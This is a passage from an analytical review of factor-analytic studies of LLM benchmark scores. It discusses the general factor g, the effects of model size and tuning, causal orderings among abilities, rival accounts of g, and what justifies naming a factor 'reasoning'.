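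P = 1/(1 + e^(−(a₀g + aₖsₖ − b)))

where a₀ and aₖ are the item's discriminations on the general factor and on its benchmark's factor, and b is its difficulty. The table gives some of the estimated effects. A unit is roughly one standard deviation of the factor.

| Factor | Ten times the parameters | Instruction tuning or chat template | Chat tuning | Pretraining only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | −0.22 | −1.05 | −1.19 |
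| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.08 | −0.31 | −0.40 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 1.82 | −0.84 | −0.86 |
| MATH | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.92 | −0.61 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | −1.03 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | −0.66 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| BBH | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Model size mostly affects g, and the estimate of that effect is stable. Hardy and colleagues define a slope's reliability as its square divided by the sum of its square and its variance across random draws of items. The reliability is 0.97 for g and 0.57 for MMLU-Pro. These values imply that the slope's standard deviation across draws is about 0.18 for g and 0.45 for MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro figure is nearly as large as the slope itself, so the estimated extra effect of size on knowledge depends heavily on which questions were drawn.

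Larger LLMs can score higher on a benchmark even when the slope of its factor on size is near zero. BBH scores, for example, rise with size through g. Hardy and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the GPQA and BBH slopes that size brings diminishing returns for complex reasoning, because those factors contain only what is left after g, and small samples of items measure them poorly. They also describe a small negative effect of size on the MuSR factor, but their table gives a slope of 0.04 with a reliability of 0.07, which shows no clear effect in either direction.

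The tuning labels overlap, since a chat LLM normally also uses a chat template, a wrapper that marks the turns of a conversation. With both effects added, a chat LLM is 1.84 higher than a merely pretrained LLM on the IFEval factor, 1.21 lower on the MuSR factor and only 0.08 lower on g. Tuning for conversation seems to change the profile of an LLM's abilities much more than their general level. It could also explain why every structure overestimated the link between IFEval and MuSR. Hardy and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may impair flexible reasoning. The template might instead interfere with how LLMs answer MuSR's multiple-choice questions, though BBH and MMLU-Pro are also multiple-choice and show no such loss. Hardy and colleagues warn against reading any of these estimates as causal, because the quality of the labels is unknown and developers choose which LLMs to tune.

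Hardy and colleagues found that the relationship between LLM size and g became stronger after adjusting for contributor and tuning. If g reflected a developer's resources, and larger LLMs scored higher only because they came from better teams, adjusting for contributor should have weakened the relationship. However, the contributor label is only a rough grouping, and larger LLMs from one team may also have received more training.

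Ranking LLMs by g instead of by their average score changes the order moderately overall and much more at the top. The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the LLMs in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one LLM in the top 1% kept its place, compared with 64% of those in the bottom 1%. Hardy and colleagues attribute this to noise in the leaderboard. Random noise is an unlikely explanation, though, because nearly half of the top 1% would have stayed there if scores were normally distributed and the overall agreement were the same. The leaders may owe their position to strengths on particular benchmarks, such as IFEval or MATH, that count towards the average but not towards g. Whether this is a flaw in the leaderboard depends on whether its users want those strengths.

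### The earlier parameter counts

Ilić and Gignac used a simpler method, first calculating each LLM's factor scores and then correlating them with parameter counts for 577 LLMs, leaving out two very large ones. The correlation was 0.54 for the general factor and 0.11 for the reading and knowledge factor. The corresponding rank correlations were 0.62 and 0.42.

They found that general ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and rose slowly after 30 billion. They describe this as diminishing returns, but they plotted ability against the number of parameters rather than its logarithm. The range from 0.1 to 10 billion covers two tenfold increases and the range from 10 to 80 billion covers less than one, so a constant gain per tenfold increase would produce a similar curve. The choice of scale may also explain part of the difference from Kearns,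 who used logarithms and found that size explained 47% of the dominant factor, compared with the 29% implied by their correlation of 0.54.

Knowledge appears to depend less on size in Ilić and Gignac's study than in Hardy and colleagues', where MMLU-Pro was the only benchmark factor with a sizeable slope. But the two factors have little in common beyond the name. Ilić and Gignac's factor includes reading tests, and probably HellaSwag, on which many LLMs scored near the maximum, and it excludes whatever those tests share with mathematics.

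### An order among abilities

LLMs made by ordinary fine-tuning of the same base model have the same size and original training. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, therefore looked for causal relations among the abilities of LLMs with the same base, to remove the largest common cause of those abilities. They analysed more than 1,500 leaderboard entries.

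The method assumes that abilities affect one another linearly and in a fixed order within each base, although the strength of the effects can differ between bases. It also assumes that each benchmark score is a weighted sum of abilities, with the same weights for every base. Correlations alone can't establish a causal order, so the method also uses statistical independence and differences between bases. It first applies independent component analysis, which searches for sources that are statistically independent, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. This works only if the sources aren't normally distributed. The method then compares the bases. The first ability in the order isn't caused by any of the others, so the same combination of benchmarks should recover it in every base. The program tries every possible order and keeps the one for which the bases agree best.

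The main analysis used fine-tunes of four base models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters. In these models, Jin and colleagues found three abilities in a chain. They call the first general problem solving, and it is related to BBH and MMLU-Pro. It affects instruction following, which in turn affects mathematics.

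The direction of the first link is uncertain. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller base models, the first ability turned into a trade-off between general reasoning and instruction following, while the other two stayed much the same. They also acknowledge a deeper problem, which is that any amount of an earlier ability can be mixed into the definition of a later one without changing the fit. For any single base model, the abilities can therefore be defined so that all the arrows between them disappear. Only the differences between base models' arrows don't depend on how the abilities are defined, so the strength shown for an effect is not very informative.

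An experiment by Jin and colleagues gives the second link some independent support. They fine-tuned three base LLMs on about 500 instruction-following examples and saw a noticeable gain on the hardest MATH problems. They suggest that some of this gain may come from following the test's instructions better, such as presenting the answer as required, rather than from better mathematics. Tuning on mathematics alone would be a stronger test, since the chain implies that this should leave instruction following unchanged.

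### Rival accounts of g

None of these regressions settles what g is. Five accounts are in play, and more than one could be partly right.

| Account | Why scores correlate | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Single ability | One capacity helps with every test | Any change to it moves all tests in proportion to their general loadings |
| Scale and training effort | Some LLMs get more of everything | Correlations almost vanish among LLMs with equal computing power, data and tuning |
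| Overlapping skills | Tests draw on some of the same small skills | Training for one test helps another only as far as they use the same skills |
| Mutual reinforcement | Progress in one ability speeds up others | Correlations between abilities grow in the course of training |
| Shared format or contamination | Tests have a format in common, or their answers are in the training data | Correlations fall when the questions are new and the formats differ |

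Parameter count alone can't account for g, because the BBH tasks still correlated 0.48 on average after Kearns controlled for it. But parameter count is a crude measure of training effort, which also includes the amount and quality of data. If effort as a whole were the only common cause of the 19 scores, and the log of parameter count correlated 0.69 with effort, controlling for parameter count would lower the average correlation from 0.64 to the 0.48 that Kearns found. The result therefore doesn't rule out training effort as the explanation for g. Ilić and Gignac note that they couldn't examine this possibility because they lacked data on training for enough LLMs. A study would need data on the computing power and text used to train each LLM, and ideally a set of LLMs that match on both but differ in other ways.

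The general factor could also reflect both training effort and a single ability, since effort could work by raising one capacity. We can distinguish the two explanations when models differ in something other than effort. If two designs use the same data and computing power, and one is better at all of reasoning, mathematics, code and reading, effort can't explain the difference.

The third account is Thomson's, described earlier, in which g is the overlap between large sets of skills. For LLMs, the skills might include copying a name from earlier in a text, carrying a digit, or keeping to a list format. Researchers could try to find these skills inside an LLM, disable them one at a time and record which benchmark scores fall. Kearns recommends interventions of this kind. If g is a single capacity, disabling some component should lower scores on every benchmark, whereas on Thomson's account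 different components should affect different benchmarks. So far, as the philosopher Timo Freiesleben points out, research on the internal workings of LLMs has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, which isn't enough to decide between the two accounts.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the fourth account, mutualism, for human intelligence in 2006. In their theory each ability has its own limit, and the limits are unrelated, but progress in one ability supports the others. When growth has stopped, ability i has reached

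xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where Kᵢ is the limit it would have reached alone and Mᵢⱼ is the support it gets from ability j. Take four abilities with unrelated limits of equal variance, and let every M be 0.2. The finished abilities then all correlate 0.67, and a one-factor model fits them perfectly although no common cause exists. An LLM might develop in a similar way if, for instance, learning to program made mathematical text easier to learn from.

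Researchers can't distinguish this from a single ability using the benchmark scores of finished LLMs, but they could using scores saved during training. They would train many LLMs on different mixtures of data, test each one at several stages, and check whether the correlations between abilities strengthen. They would have to account for the range of ability among the LLMs, which also widens during training and raises correlations by itself.

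Format and contamination are the easiest explanations to test. Kearns acknowledges that all 19 BBH tasks are multiple-choice and that this limits the conclusions. If an LLM's developers trained it on the answers to many public benchmarks, its scores would be high on all of them for a reason unrelated to ability. A set of unpublished questions on the same subjects, half of them open-ended, would reveal both problems. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning expertise that LLMs acquired from material resembling the tests. Settling that would require unfamiliar kinds of problems, because such expertise would also help with new questions of a familiar kind.

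### What it takes to name a factor

Some researchers avoid the question of what factors are. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) treats the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive, so factors only summarise how performance varies across tasks. On that view, a list of loadings is enough to identify a factor. Naming it "reasoning" claims more, because readers will expect everything the word implies about people.

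Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, examines what would justify such a name and compares three answers from the philosophy of psychology. Denny Borsboom's causal account requires that the ability exists and that differences in it cause differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding for LLMs, since nobody has shown what it would mean for an LLM to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence warrants the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this does little to help establish what the ability is.

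The third answer, which Freiesleben defends, is Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. A network for reasoning would specify the narrow tasks that reasoning comprises, and would include the expectations that reasoning correlates with working memory and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would draw up the network first and then build benchmarks for each task. They would check that independent benchmarks of the same task agree and that scores predict the practical outcomes they should predict. They would combine the tasks into a reasoning score only after these checks, and then compare the score's correlations with those expected from the network.

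A well-fitting factor model can confirm that certain tests belong together, but the same column of loadings could be named "reasoning", "mathematics" or "test-taking skill". These interpretations imply different results on tests outside the model.

Borsboom's objection to this approach is that correlations aren't enough, however large they are. Freiesleben replies that the expected correlations are at least necessary, since they must appear if an ability does cause the scores. Even if no such cause exists, a match between network and data gives researchers some justification for using the word. This reply is reasonable for describing and predicting what LLMs do. It helps a developer less in working out what further training will change, because rival accounts of g can imply the same correlations but different effects of training.

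Freiesleben and Kearns disagree about where the network should come from. Freiesleben would start with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, because it is well tested and keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, and would revise it for LLMs where necessary. Kearns considers it misguided to impose theories of human cognition on systems that have scaling laws and can memorise test answers, and prefers to build theories from LLM data. When the data conflict with the network, as they did for Ilić and Gignac's four-ability model, Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmarks before the theory. That was justified in this case, because the tests covered fluid reasoning poorly. But the same advice could protect a wrong theory indefinitely. Researchers would need to say in advance which benchmarks they accept as good measures, so that the next failure counts as evidence against the theory.
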